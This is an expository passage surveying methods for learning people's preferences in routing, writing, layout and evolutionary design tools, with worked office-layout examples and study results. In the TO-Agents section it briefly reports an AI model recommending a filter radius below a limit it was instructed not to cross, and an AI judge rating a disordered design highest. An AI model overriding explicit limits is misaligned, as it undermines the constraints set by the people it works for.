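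In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, the winners, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), calculated the quickest possible alternative to each of 1,107 routes that Amazon had rated as high quality. The drivers' routes took 12.9% more travel time on average, or about 204 minutes instead of 181. Cook and colleagues took this as a sign that drivers follow constraints that travel time doesn't capture. They looked for patterns in the past routes and wrote a program that searched for short routes while penalising any that broke those patterns.

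Amazon had already divided each driver's stops into small zones, which *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) identifies as key information in the challenge. In *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2022) learned the probable order of the zones from past routes and used a conventional route solver to order the stops within each zone. They scored 0.0374, comparable to the top three teams. A lower score means a closer match to the driver's route, based on the order of the stops and the travel times between them.

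The score therefore measured how well a program imitated drivers, not whether its routes were good. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the challenge for leaving out the total cost of the route, which is one of the industry's main objectives. The criticism seems fair, because a program with a perfect score would reproduce all of the 12.9% extra time. Some of that time may reflect drivers' knowledge of traffic and parking. Some may come from how the warehouse sorts parcels or loads vans, which Cook and colleagues also mention as possible constraints. A driver who visits zones in the order the parcels are arranged in the van may have no preference for that order.

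### Describing a style in words

Counts and stored repairs show what someone did, but they don't describe what the person likes. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, developed a method called CIPHER in which a language model writes that description. For each new text, the program works as follows:

1. It finds the most similar earlier requests and retrieves the descriptions stored with them.
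2. The language model combines these into one description and uses it to write a draft.
3. The user edits the draft, and the program measures the edit cost by counting the tokens that the user added, deleted or replaced.
4. If the cost is very low, the program stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

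The language model doesn't change, so the method avoids the expense of fine-tuning a separate model for each user. The fourth step treats a nearly untouched draft as a success. If the program prompted the language model to explain such a small edit, the model would wrongly answer that the user had no preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on the two writing tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted: summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The documents came from five sources and the notes from four, and each source had its own hidden preference. For example, the simulated user preferred Wikipedia articles summarised as bullet points and news reports as playful stories for children. CIPHER wasn't told which source a document came from. GPT-4 simulated the user by checking whether a draft matched the hidden preference and editing it only if it didn't.

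The table gives the total edit cost over 200 drafts, averaged over three runs. All the methods that looked for similar requests measured similarity the same way and retrieved five requests.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits, without descriptions | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
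| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about a third for summaries and two thirds for emails. With another similarity measure, the reduction for emails was 73%. CIPHER also processed less than half as much text as the method that reused whole edits. For summaries, using a single description of the user's style (second row) was worse than no learning, probably because it pushed every draft towards a style that suited only some contexts.

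A description can reduce editing without being right. The researchers checked whether each description was closer to the correct hidden preference than to those for the other sources. For emails, the version that needed the least editing passed this check only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Other versions were right more often but needed more editing.

Some mistakes also lasted. For summaries of research papers, the simulated user wanted the style of a tweet, with simple English and emojis. By the 20th draft, CIPHER's description of the preference included emojis, but it also included bullet points, which the user hadn't wanted and which were still there at the 193rd draft. Gao and colleagues found that the most common cause of failures was a wrong explanation of the edit. For instance, the language model often missed that the user wanted shorter text.

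People took part only in small follow-up tests. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on similar past edits. Three others edited summaries to match preferences the researchers gave them, and left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Nobody edited a text to suit their own taste, so the tests don't show how well CIPHER would describe a real person's style.

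### Data, readability and change

The three approaches suit different amounts and kinds of data.

| | Stored repairs | Route probabilities | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the tests | 200 nurse-roster repairs, or about 1,100 factory repairs | 201 company plans, or 6,112 Amazon routes | 200 edited drafts |
| What the user can inspect | The old repair behind a suggestion | How often one stop followed another | A sentence that the user can rewrite |
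| What carries over to a new problem | Repairs from similar situations | Legs between customers that appear in past plans | Descriptions from similar requests |
| Effect of age | Old and new cases count equally | Recent plans can count for more | Old and new descriptions count equally |

These numbers aren't minimums, because most of the studies didn't test how little data would be enough. The amount needed also depends on how similar the problems are. CABINS repaired 20-job schedules using cases from 10-job schedules, and the results were only slightly worse than when it had learned from 20-job schedules. Route probabilities transfer less well, because a customer who has never appeared in a plan has no history. Canoy and colleagues treat every stop as equally likely to come after such a customer.

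A written description is the easiest to read, but correcting it may take more than one change. CIPHER stores a description after every draft, so if a user deletes "bullet points" from one, the next request may retrieve five others that still include it. A practical system would need to apply the correction to all related descriptions. It would also need to show the user which situations each description covers, because a preference for informal emails to friends shouldn't affect emails to a manager.

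The route-learning method deals with change most explicitly, as Canoy and colleagues propose several ways to give recent plans more weight. In the steepest, with their default setting, if last Monday's plan has a weight of 1, the plan from the Monday before has a weight of 0.3 and the one before that 0.09. This might help because the company's workload changed partway through the nine months, when an average day fell from 35 stops and nine vehicles to 25 stops and six vehicles. The disadvantage is that an arrangement planners use only in December would have almost no weight by the following December.

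Miyashita and Sycara believed that CABINS could adapt to changing preferences but left this to future work. Gao and colleagues also recognise that preferences can change, but their tests kept the preference for each type of document fixed.

### When a habit outlives its reason

Past plans show what people did under the conditions at the time. Suppose roadworks closed the bridge between the bakery and the school, so for ten Mondays the van went from the bakery to the hotel first. The records would look the same if the planner liked that order. When the bridge reopens, the program still gives the hotel the higher probability and the lower cost, although the van no longer has to avoid the bridge.

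If all plans count equally, the planner has to send the van straight to the school 11 times before that becomes the more probable choice. With the steep weighting above, once is enough, because the latest plan outweighs all the earlier ones together. But that helps only if the planner makes the change. If the program proposes the hotel and the planner accepts it without thinking about the bridge, the accepted plan becomes the newest evidence for the old habit. Weighting recent plans more heavily then preserves the habit, because the program itself proposed those plans.

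Real records probably contain a lot of this repetition. The planners Canoy and colleagues studied reused old plans, so ten identical plans might reflect a single decision. Cook and colleagues point out that Amazon's drivers also started from routes Amazon proposed, so the routes they drove partly reflect the company's software.

Stored repairs carry the same risk. The Nottingham cases record each nurse's gender and whether the nurse comes from abroad, among other properties, because the ward considered both when it made rosters. If a visa rule had once kept international nurses off certain shifts, the program could keep them off after the rule ended, and it would do the same to newly hired international nurses whom the rule had never affected.

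The most direct protection is to record the constraints in force, as suggested earlier for edit logs. If every plan from those ten Mondays has a note about the closed bridge, the program can ignore those plans or give them less weight when the bridge reopens. For constraints that nobody recorded, the program could occasionally show the planner its usual route beside the quickest one, with the difference in minutes. It should also count an accepted proposal as weaker evidence than an edit.

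## Adding the learned criterion to the objective

Once a program has learned that the designer wants desks to face the door, it can add that criterion to its next search as a weighted term in the total score, a minimum requirement, a further objective in a Pareto search, or an item in a priority order. These methods can produce different layouts from the same edit.

### Four methods, one edit

Suppose the program has to choose between layout A (8, 6, 2), layout B (7, 6, 5) and a new layout C (4, 5, 9). In C, nine of the ten desks face the door, but the office is less compact and slightly darker. The client's stated objective counts only compactness and daylight, so A scores 14, B scores 13 and C scores 9.

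| Method | Instruction to the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted term | Find the highest total with weights of (0.8, 1, 0.6) | B, with 14.6 against 13.6 for A and C |
| Minimum requirement | Turn at least five desks to the door, then find the highest stated score | B, because A fails and C has a lower stated score |
| Further objective | Find every layout that is Pareto-optimal on all three criteria | A, B and C |
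| Priority order | Turn as many desks as possible to the door, and use the stated score only to break ties | C |

A weighted term lets one criterion make up for another. With these weights, turning one more desk to the door is worth 0.75 points of compactness. Such a trade-off suits a matter of taste, but the right weight depends on the criterion's scale. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system for finding mistakes in optimisation models written by AI, lists differences in scale and units among the common causes of wrong weights. If the office program measured door-facing as a percentage and kept the weight of 0.6, C would win by 62.2 to 41.6.

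A minimum requirement allows no such compensation. It suits a convention that the client treats as a rule, but someone has to choose the number. The designer stopped at five desks, which shows that five were enough that day, not that four would have been unacceptable. A minimum of three, four or five would select B, six would select C, and ten would rule out all three layouts.

A Pareto search doesn't need a weight or a minimum, so a wrong number can't eliminate a good layout. But someone still has to choose from the list of layouts it produces, and that list tends to grow with each added criterion. A program can also run a Pareto search first and apply the weights afterwards. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022) compared this with searching directly for the best weighted score in software-engineering problems, and found that the advantage of the Pareto search depended on the weights. It recommends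 a trial run when one criterion has nearly all the weight, because a Pareto search can have trouble finding the most extreme solutions.

A priority order is right when someone really means "cost first, emissions second", which *OptArgus* says arbitrary weights fail to express. One edit is poor evidence for such a strict rule. The designer gave up one point of compactness to turn three desks, but under a priority order the optimiser would give up any amount of compactness to turn one more.

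The reverse order, which ranks layouts by stated score and uses door-facing only to break ties, is safer. If only exact ties count, the program still selects A and the edit has no effect. But if all layouts within one point of the best stated score count as tied, A and B both qualify and B wins on door-facing. This tolerance suits a new criterion because the client loses at most one point of stated score if the program has inferred the wrong preference from the edit.

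### Setting and learning a minimum

People often have both a target they hope to reach and a limit they won't cross. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) lets users set both. In one kind of radiotherapy for cervical cancer, for example, a clinician may want the dose to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse to accept less than 90%. The program shows a few Pareto-optimal plans, the clinician adjusts one target or limit, and the program searches again. It also relaxes a limit slightly to check whether that would allow a much better plan.

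That check would be useful in the office. If the client demanded at least six desks facing the door, the program would select C. Lowering the minimum by one desk would allow B and raise the stated score from 9 to 13, which the client would probably want to know.

Twenty-one people recruited online tried the method by choosing magazine covers that balanced realism with vivid colour. On a five-point scale, they rated it more expressive than pairwise comparisons (4.25 against 3.20), but also more mentally demanding (3.75 against 2.75). In a separate test, one expert had 30 minutes to match the approved treatment plans of three past patients. On a scale where 1 matches the approved plan, the expert's plans averaged 1.11 with targets and limits and 0.80 with pairwise comparisons. The difference is large, but it comes from a single expert.

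A program can also learn a limit from corrections. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for robots in which the person indicates only a direction, such as left or right. Each correction rules out some of the possible safety limits, and the robot then tries one near the centre of those that remain. Each correction thus removes at least 1/*r* of the remaining volume, where *r* is the number of unknown weights in the formula for the limit.

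The method therefore needs a bounded number of corrections. If two unknown weights each lie between 0 and 10, and any values within 0.5 of some ideal point are good enough, seven corrections suffice. With four unknown weights, the bound rises to 37. If the robot hasn't found an acceptable limit within the bound, it reports misspecification.

The guarantee assumes that corrections point the right way on average and that people step in before the robot crosses the limit. The second assumption is reasonable for someone steering a robot away from an obstacle. It fails in layout work, where the designer sees a finished proposal that may already have crossed the limit, so a layout program would need a modified version of the method.

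### How the search magnifies an error

Suppose the designer's true weights are (0.8, 1, 0.6), but the program has estimated the last one incorrectly. The table shows the totals the program would calculate.

| Learned weight on door-facing | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 10.0 | A |
| 0.6 | 13.6 | 14.6 | 13.6 | B |
| 0.8 | 14.0 | 15.6 | 15.4 | B |
| 1.0 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 17.2 | C |

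With a weight of 1.0, the program selects C and calculates its value as 17.2. Its value to the designer is 13.6, the same as the original layout A. The overestimate cancels the whole benefit of learning from the edit, and the client is worse off, with a stated score of 9 instead of 14.

Part of the problem is that the selected layout changes suddenly, because each desk either faces the door or doesn't. B and C tie at a weight of 0.85, so a weight of 0.84 selects B and 0.86 selects C, which turns four more desks and loses 4 points of stated score. In other problems, such as choosing a thermostat setting, the solution might change smoothly. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts, and knee solutions* (2025) gives an example that minimises two objectives, *x*² and (*x* − 1)². The best *x* is the second weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so raising the second weight from 1 to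 1.1 while the first stays at 1 moves *x* only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The error also pushes every proposal in the same direction. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves that, with two objectives, increasing one objective's share of the weight never makes the selected solution worse on that objective or better on the other. If we treat compactness and daylight as one combined objective, overestimating the weight on door-facing can worsen that objective but never improve it, so mistakes in different offices won't cancel out.

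The search adds to the problem by favouring the layouts whose value the program overestimates most. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 1.0 adds 0.4 for each desk that faces the door, so A gains 0.8, B gains 2 and C gains 3.6. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the general problem, known as the winner's curse or optimizer's curse, in which an optimiser can systematically exploit a model's remaining errors even when the model predicts its training data very accurately.

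A larger search gives it more errors to exploit. For random errors, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how much the best-looking of *K* candidates overstates its true value on average:

(1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*.

Here *h*² is the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects real differences, *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and *κ* is the average maximum of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. If half of the variation is real and *σ* is 2 points, the top scorer among 10 layouts is overrated by about 1.5 points on average, and the top scorer among 10,000 by about 3.9. The formula doesn't apply directly to the office, because an error in a weight affects similar layouts in similar ways, but it shows why a more thorough search can select a layout that falls further short of its score.

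A weight that is right for familiar layouts can be wrong for others. The edit from A to B shows that the designer wanted five desks to face the door instead of two. It provides no evidence that the ninth desk matters as much as the third, but a weighted sum gives them equal value. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case of a model that is accurate on average but has the wrong form. In one version, the model predicts that the option it recommends will achieve 95% of the best possible result, but that option achieves nothing. Randomised data and separate data for checking the model don't prevent this, because the optimiser moves to a region where the model is much less accurate than usual.

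### Checking a weight before relying on it

The simplest check is to repeat the search with slightly different weights. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation* (2026), which is about survey design, notes that the number of searches grows quickly. Trying five values for each of three weights takes 125 searches. Testing only a few weights near the current ones takes fewer. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) adds that evenly spaced weights don't necessarily produce evenly spaced solutions, so a test can miss a layout that is best only within a narrow range of weights.

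In the office example, layout B scores best for any weight between about 0.27 and 0.85. If the program estimates the weight at 0.6, give or take 0.1, it can propose B with some confidence. If the weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, B is still the safest choice, because it is never more than 0.6 points behind the best layout, while C can be 1.8 points behind and A 2.8.

Adjusting the predicted score after the search is less useful. *Beating the Winner's Curse* points out that this improves the estimate of a solution's value but doesn't help find a better one. Learning that C is worth less than 17.2 doesn't make the program select B. The uncertainty has to affect the search itself, for example by giving a doubtful criterion less weight.

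### From moved windows to priorities

Song and colleagues' system for headset users combines a priority order with a Pareto search. It scores a layout of virtual windows on five costs: neck strain, shoulder load, poor viewing distance, distance from the centre of view, and poor semantic agreement, which is high when windows are far from related physical objects. After the user moves between one and three windows, the program takes these steps:

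1. It calculates how the move changed each cost for those windows. The printed formula is (cost after − cost before) / maximum possible cost.
2. It averages the changes over all the user's edits so far. The first edit counts once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on.
3. It sorts the objectives into three tiers. An average change above 0.2 means high priority, one from 0 to 0.2 means middle priority, and a negative one means low priority.
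4. It runs a new evolutionary search, which improves a population of 100 layouts over 80 generations. Objectives in a higher tier always come before those in a lower tier, while objectives in the same tier trade off as in an ordinary Pareto search.
5. From the resulting layouts, it picks the one closest to the user's edit, judged by the five costs of the windows the user moved. It then rearranges all the windows to match.

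The user can repeat the process until satisfied. The averaging reduces the effect of a single careless move and gives recent edits more weight. For example, if three successive edits changed an objective by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a plain average would be 0.2, which is middle priority, but the weighted average is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.23, which is high priority.

The formula in step 1 contradicts the written explanation. Song and colleagues write that someone who moves a window to reduce neck strain probably cares about neck strain. But the formula subtracts the old value from the new one, so reducing neck strain from 60% to 30% of its maximum gives −0.3, and step 3 then assigns it low priority. Increasing neck strain by the same amount would give it high priority. This is more likely to be a misprint than a fault in the program, because a system that prioritised whatever users had just made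 worse would be unlikely to save them work. Anyone who rebuilds the system should still reverse the subtraction.

The office scores need no reversal, because higher is better. Going from A to B changes compactness by −0.1, daylight by 0 and door-facing by 0.3, as shares of the maximum. Door-facing therefore gets high priority, daylight medium and compactness low. As with the full-step update, a single edit gives low priority to something the client asked for.

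Step 5 can correct an excessive priority only if the search has kept a moderate layout such as B. If the search keeps both B and C, the program picks B, because B is exactly what the designer produced. But C beats B on the only high-priority objective, so a strict priority order may discard B before step 5.

### What the headset study found

Twelve people aged 22 to 27 arranged seven windows in a virtual café or home office, first as they liked and then with the five objectives in mind. They used the full system and two alternatives, one of which was purely manual. The other, like the full system, picked the Pareto-optimal layout closest to the user's edit, but its search had no priority tiers.

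Participants moved significantly fewer windows with the full system than with the version without tiers (*p* = 0.01) or the manual method (*p* < 0.0001). They also ranked its layouts above those from the version without tiers (*p* = 0.02), but not significantly above the layouts they made by hand. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly among the three methods.

The comparison with the version without tiers is more informative than the comparison with the manual condition, because the instructions were the same and only the search differed. The researchers told people in the manual condition to review every window and adjust any they disliked, but told people in the other two conditions to move one to three windows as an example and let the program refine the rest. Those instructions alone could account for some of the difference in the number of windows moved.

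Song and colleagues suggest that the system keeps the flexibility of manual arrangement, since people ranked the two sets of layouts similarly. This is only weak support, because a study with 12 people could easily have missed a real difference. They also found no significant difference between the two tasks, and take this as a sign that the system works even when users have preferences outside the five objectives. That is possible, but the system doesn't lock windows the user has placed, so it could move a window again when someone wanted it to stay in one place.

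### When the preference is about appearance

All these methods need a criterion that the program can calculate, but preferences about appearance often lack one. Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) tried a way around this in *TO-Agents*, which uses topology optimisation, a method that distributes a limited amount of material to make an object as stiff as possible. A designer asked for a phone stand and a supporting beam that branched like trees. The system kept stiffness as the objective and changed the solver's settings until the result looked right. The designer stated this preference in words, so the system did not have to infer it from edits.

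After each run, an AI model that can interpret images received views of the structure from six sides and suggested new settings, such as the share of the available space that material could fill. Another model rated the complexity of each design's branching from 1 to 5. The researchers ran ten trials for each object, with four rounds of revision in each trial. For each object, six trials produced at least one design that met the request. When the first model received neither the images nor the results of earlier rounds, only one of ten phone-stand trials succeeded.

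Changing settings can overshoot, just as raising a weight can. In one trial, the model cut the share of space filled with material from 15% to 10%, 5%, 3% and then 2%. The judge's score rose from 3 to 4.5 and then fell, because there was too little material left to form more than a few main branches. In another trial, the model recommended a filter radius (the setting that controls the minimum thickness of the branches) of 1.0 and then 0.5, despite an instruction not to go below 1.5. A limit like that should be a hard constraint in the solver, so that the model can't override it.

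The judge was also an unreliable stand-in for human taste. Its scores matched those of four human reviewers exactly in 32% of cases for the phone stand and 20% for the beam, while pairs of reviewers agreed with each other in at least 40% of cases for both. In one phone-stand trial, it gave its highest score to a disordered structure without the organised branching the designer wanted. Its instructions rewarded complexity, and a disordered structure can be more complex than an organised one. Stewart and colleagues didn't compare the system with designers changing the settings themselves, so it isn't clear how much work it would save them.

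## Evolutionary search guided by a learned preference

The system Song and colleagues built for headset users relies on an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of solutions at once. The algorithm scores every solution, keeps the better ones and uses them to make new ones. For office layouts, it might join the left half of one layout to the right half of another, or turn a single desk at random. It then scores the new layouts and repeats the process. Each round is called a generation. The algorithm needs only a score for each layout, so a person's opinion can replace the formula that calculates the score.

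### A person in place of the score

In interactive evolutionary computation, human judgement supplies all or part of the score that decides which candidates survive. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, traces the idea to a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins described in 1986. The program drew branching figures, Dawkins chose the ones he preferred, and the program randomly changed the number and angles of their branches. Repeating this produced figures that looked like insects.

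Takagi's survey covers about 250 papers, on subjects ranging from computer art to hearing aids, where only the wearer can judge how a setting sounds. In the Japanese version (2002), Takagi mentions a program for arranging furniture that combines a score based on design knowledge with the user's judgement, and adds that some people may want the layout to follow feng shui.

With a program like this, the office designer wouldn't have to name a criterion. If they kept choosing layouts with desks facing the door, those layouts would spread through the population, even if the program didn't measure which way desks face. But although the program would find a good layout for that room, it wouldn't learn anything it could apply to the next one.

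Choosing among candidates also helps some people more than others. In one experiment Takagi describes, people lit a computer-generated figure either by adjusting the lights themselves or by rating an evolutionary algorithm's suggestions. The algorithm significantly helped people with little or no lighting experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights quickly by hand. An experienced office designer may likewise find it easier to move a desk directly than to wait for the algorithm to move it.

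People can also contribute more than scores. Takagi describes a nurse-scheduling program in which the head nurse adds a constraint when a proposed roster is unacceptable, and the search starts again. This makes the head nurse an enricher, because the new constraint changes the problem.

### How soon people tire

Takagi calls fatigue the biggest remaining problem in the field and gives 10 or 20 generations as the usual maximum for one person. Screen size also limits the population. One art program in the survey shows 20 images at a time, so 20 generations would require 400 judgements. Song and colleagues' automatic search goes through about 8,000 layouts, which would take a person about 22 hours at ten seconds each.

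The limit affects newer work too. Ou and colleagues stopped their photograph and news-summary sessions after 20 rounds to limit participants' time, although their optimiser was not evolutionary. Sounds are even harder to judge, because people can't hear several at once and have to compare each one with their memory of the others.

In tests Takagi reports, rating candidates on five or seven levels instead of about 100 significantly reduced users' fatigue. The coarser ratings slowed the search noticeably only after tens or hundreds of generations, which few people would reach. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a large population but asked the user to pick only one favourite from a small selection every few generations. This took a tenth as many judgements as a standard interactive search, but they tested it on an artificial problem with a known best answer, which matters of taste don't have.

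*QUIVER* (2026) treats fatigue as a rising cost. The price of its more demanding type of question is

starting cost × (1 + *αn*),

where *n* is the number of such questions so far and *α* sets how quickly the person tires. If *α* is 0.05, the price has doubled after 20 questions. In simulations with three objectives, the program asked 159 questions of all types when *α* was 0, 92 when it was 0.05, and 70 when it was 0.15. Average regret was 0, 0.03 and 0.14. The program could therefore drop the first 67 questions at little cost, although there were only five runs per setting and the results varied widely. The formula makes later questions more expensive but doesn't make the answers less reliable, as real fatigue probably would.

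### Letting a model judge most candidates

A more ambitious remedy is to train a model on the person's choices and use it to score most of the candidates. One program in Takagi's survey predicts scores for 200 candidates and shows the user only the best 10. A method from the University of Illinois ranks the user's choices from worst to best, then fits a "synthetic fitness" function that the search can use without further input from the user.

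The early results were mixed. One method in Takagi's survey predicted scores well in simulation but did not significantly reduce fatigue when people used it. Takagi suggests two difficulties. Many models weighted every feature equally when measuring how similar two candidates were, although the mouth and eyebrows affect the impression of a face much more than the hair does. People's ratings also drift, because they judge each candidate relative to the others in its generation.

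*Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* reports a more encouraging test, on the design of a part for a microscopic machine. A predictor with four simple rules matched users' scores 77% of the time on average, which the researchers equate to 51% less human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but worse on data from users, because people scored the designs so differently. A model trained on many people's scores may therefore fit none of them well, while a model trained on one person's scores has far fewer examples to learn from.

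### The Designer Preference Model

In *Learning the Designer's Preferences to Drive Evolution*, Alvarez and Font (2020) tried to learn one person's preferences without interrupting their work. They added a model of those preferences to the Evolutionary Dungeon Designer, a tool for making rooms in adventure games. The designer places walls, treasure and enemies by hand while an evolutionary algorithm takes these edits into account and generates alternatives in the background. The suggestions appear in a grid whose two axes are properties such as symmetry and leniency, and each cell shows the best room found for that combination of values. The designer can ignore the suggestions or replace the current room with one of them.

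When the designer applies a suggestion, the program takes these steps:

1. It labels the chosen room with a preference of 1.0. Other rooms get 0.2 less for each step between their cell and the chosen one, down to a minimum of 0. A room one step away gets 0.8, and a room two steps away gets 0.6.
2. It trains a small neural network to predict these labels from the tiles in each room. The network trains on 90% of the rooms, and the program tests it on the other 10%.
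3. It uses the network's predictions, together with the original score, to decide which new rooms survive.

The cells hold more rooms than they display, so one choice could produce up to 625 labelled rooms. The designer judged only one of them, and the program estimated the other labels from the grid.

The network's share of the total score depends on how well it seems to have learned:

*w*₁ = the smaller of 0.5 and (confidence × test accuracy)

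total = (1 − *w*₁) × original score + *w*₁ × predicted preference.

Confidence is high when the network assigns most of the probability to one of the six possible labels. With a confidence of 0.9 and a test accuracy of 0.4, the learned preference gets a share of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If one room has an original score of 0.8 and a predicted preference of 0.4, and another has 0.7 and 0.8, their totals are 0.66 and 0.74, so the learned preference reverses their order. The paper's formula gives both terms the share 1 − *w*₁, which must be a misprint, because the preference would then count for less as the network became more confident.

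The limit of 0.5 is a sensible safeguard, since the learned preference can never count for more than the original score. Test accuracy is a weaker safeguard, because the program also made up the test labels. Perfect accuracy would show that the network had learned the pattern of the grid, but not that the designer liked the rooms. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of a tool that generates user interfaces, used a better check, comparing its model's rankings with designers' actual selections and using only the feedback available before each selection. As feedback accumulated, the model that learned from designers' preferences did better than one that averaged their reference designs.

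### What a chosen suggestion shows

Fifteen game-design students tried the dungeon tool. They saw the usual grid of suggestions and, below it, a smaller set that the model rated highly. Alvarez and Font expected them to use the smaller set more as the model learned. The students created 105 rooms but applied only 43 suggestions, fewer than three per student on average, and mostly after building much of the dungeon by hand. Alvarez and Font judged that this was too little use to support accurate conclusions.

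The students edited rooms throughout, but the model didn't learn directly from those edits. It trained only when a student applied a suggestion, so it missed most of the evidence about what the students wanted. The applied suggestions were also a poor guide to their preferences, because students often used one as an intermediate step between a first draft and a satisfactory room.

The label of 1.0 therefore marked an intermediate layout as ideal. Suppose an office designer applies layout C because it has a useful row of desks by the door, and then moves six other desks. A model trained this way would treat C as ideal and ignore the six moves, although they show what was wrong with C. The program could instead store C and the finished layout as a before-and-after pair.

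The grid caused further problems. If a designer replaced similarity with leniency as one of the grid's axes, a room that had been next to the chosen one could end up far away, and its label could fall from 0.8 to 0. Two rooms that differed by a single tile could also get very different labels. The students also changed their aims quickly, so what the model had learned from one choice might no longer apply by the next.

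Alvarez and Font suggested using designers' edit histories and comparing each designer with groups of similar designs. In *Designer Modeling through Design Style Clustering*, Alvarez, Font and Togelius (2020) followed this up by saving the room after every edit. They collected 8,196 of these saved steps from 180 rooms, sorted them into 12 styles by the arrangement of tiles, and looked for common paths from one style to another. The paper gives the number of participants as both 40 and 48.

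If the set of styles is fixed, the program can treat a designer's change of direction as a move to a different style and doesn't have to learn a new model. This could help predict the next stage of a design. But a common path through the styles, like past delivery plans, shows what people did, not which steps they liked.

### Combining measurements with opinions

Ramírez, Romero and Ventura (2024), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization of Software Architectures*, let people comment on parts of a solution. Their program divides the classes in a piece of software, which are small units of code, into larger components. Three metrics measure how well the components hold together and how cleanly they are separated. The program gives the metrics and the engineer's opinions equal weight:

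total = 0.5 × metric score + 0.5 × opinion score.

Lower totals are better. An engineer can, for example, mark the best or worst component in a candidate, or state a preferred number of components. The program turns each opinion into a calculation it can apply to every later candidate. Suppose the engineer likes a component containing classes P, Q, R and S, and another candidate has a component with Q, R, S and T. Three of the five classes appear in both components, so the new candidate satisfies that opinion to a degree of 0.6. Engineers also state how confident they are, and the program gives more weight to confident opinions.

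This lets a few judgements guide a large search. In a study with nine students and professionals, the search stopped three times and showed three candidates each time, so each person judged nine candidates in a search that could evaluate 24,000. At each stop, one of the three candidates best matched the person's earlier opinions, so they could see whether their feedback was having an effect.

Participants' opinions changed the search. Without a person, it moved towards designs with two or three components, because large components improve two of the metrics. Many participants preferred four components. Their choices also improved the third metric, for which 0 is the best score. It averaged 0.37 in the final population, compared with 0.64 without a person. The other two metrics got worse, rising from about 0.03 to 0.17.

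It is less clear that the opinions led to better designs. The software's original developers had also used four components, but about a third of the participants had worked on that software before, so some may have remembered its structure. Among the final solutions, 77% contained a component close to one in the original design, compared with 73% when the program worked alone. Ramírez and colleagues point out that the original developers may have had criteria the metrics don't measure, so matching their design is only a rough test.

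The sessions lasted no more than an hour. On a scale from 1 to 8, participants gave average ratings of 3.4 to the statement that the session was too long and 5.1 to the statement that they had paid more attention at the beginning. They spent less time on later candidates, which could reflect either fatigue or practice. They asked to change the solutions directly, by splitting components or moving parts between them, and to undo earlier decisions. Moving one class would give the program more information than marking a whole component as the worst, because the mark counts against every class in it.

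### A preference the user can read

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns from comparisons but produces a model the user can inspect. Quadt, Čule and colleagues review about 20 interactive algorithms and rate the preference models of only four as highly interpretable. Their own model is a decision tree, which sorts solutions with a series of yes-or-no tests.

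In the office, one test might be whether at least five desks face the door. To choose a test, the program counts the comparisons in which the winner passes and the loser fails, subtracts those in which the reverse happens, and divides by the total number of comparisons, ignoring any minus sign. Suppose the designer has made four comparisons. In three, the winner has at least five desks facing the door and the loser has fewer, and in the fourth both have at least five, so the test scores 3/4 = 0.75. The program then sets aside the three comparisons that this test explains and looks for another test to explain the fourth.

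The finished tree divides the possible layouts into groups and ranks them, and the evolutionary search favours candidates in the highest-ranked group. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can represent the view that five desks facing the door are enough, so turning more desks towards the door does not raise a layout's rank. The user can also see that rule and object to it.

On artificial test problems, the method was better than two existing methods at finding the most preferred solution, but its final population was slightly worse on average. This trade-off is good when the client will build only one layout. But the tree can't reveal a criterion missing from the list.

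### Showing people that the search is improving

People find a search tiring when it asks too many questions, but they also want to see progress, as Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving through Interaction*. They worked with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws new candidates from a probability distribution and shifts it towards the candidates people rank highest. The candidates improve, but they often look too similar to rank reliably. Choosing questions only for the information they provide produces candidates that are easy to tell apart but don't visibly improve.

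The CMA-ES-IG method draws many candidates from the cloud, sorts them into groups and shows the user the one at the centre of each group. In a study, 14 people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They ranked three movements at a time and tried all three methods for both kinds of task.

| Average rating | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES | Information only |
|---|---|---|---|
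| Robot adapts to feedback (0–8) | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Easy to use (0–8) | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
| Overall ranking (0–2) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

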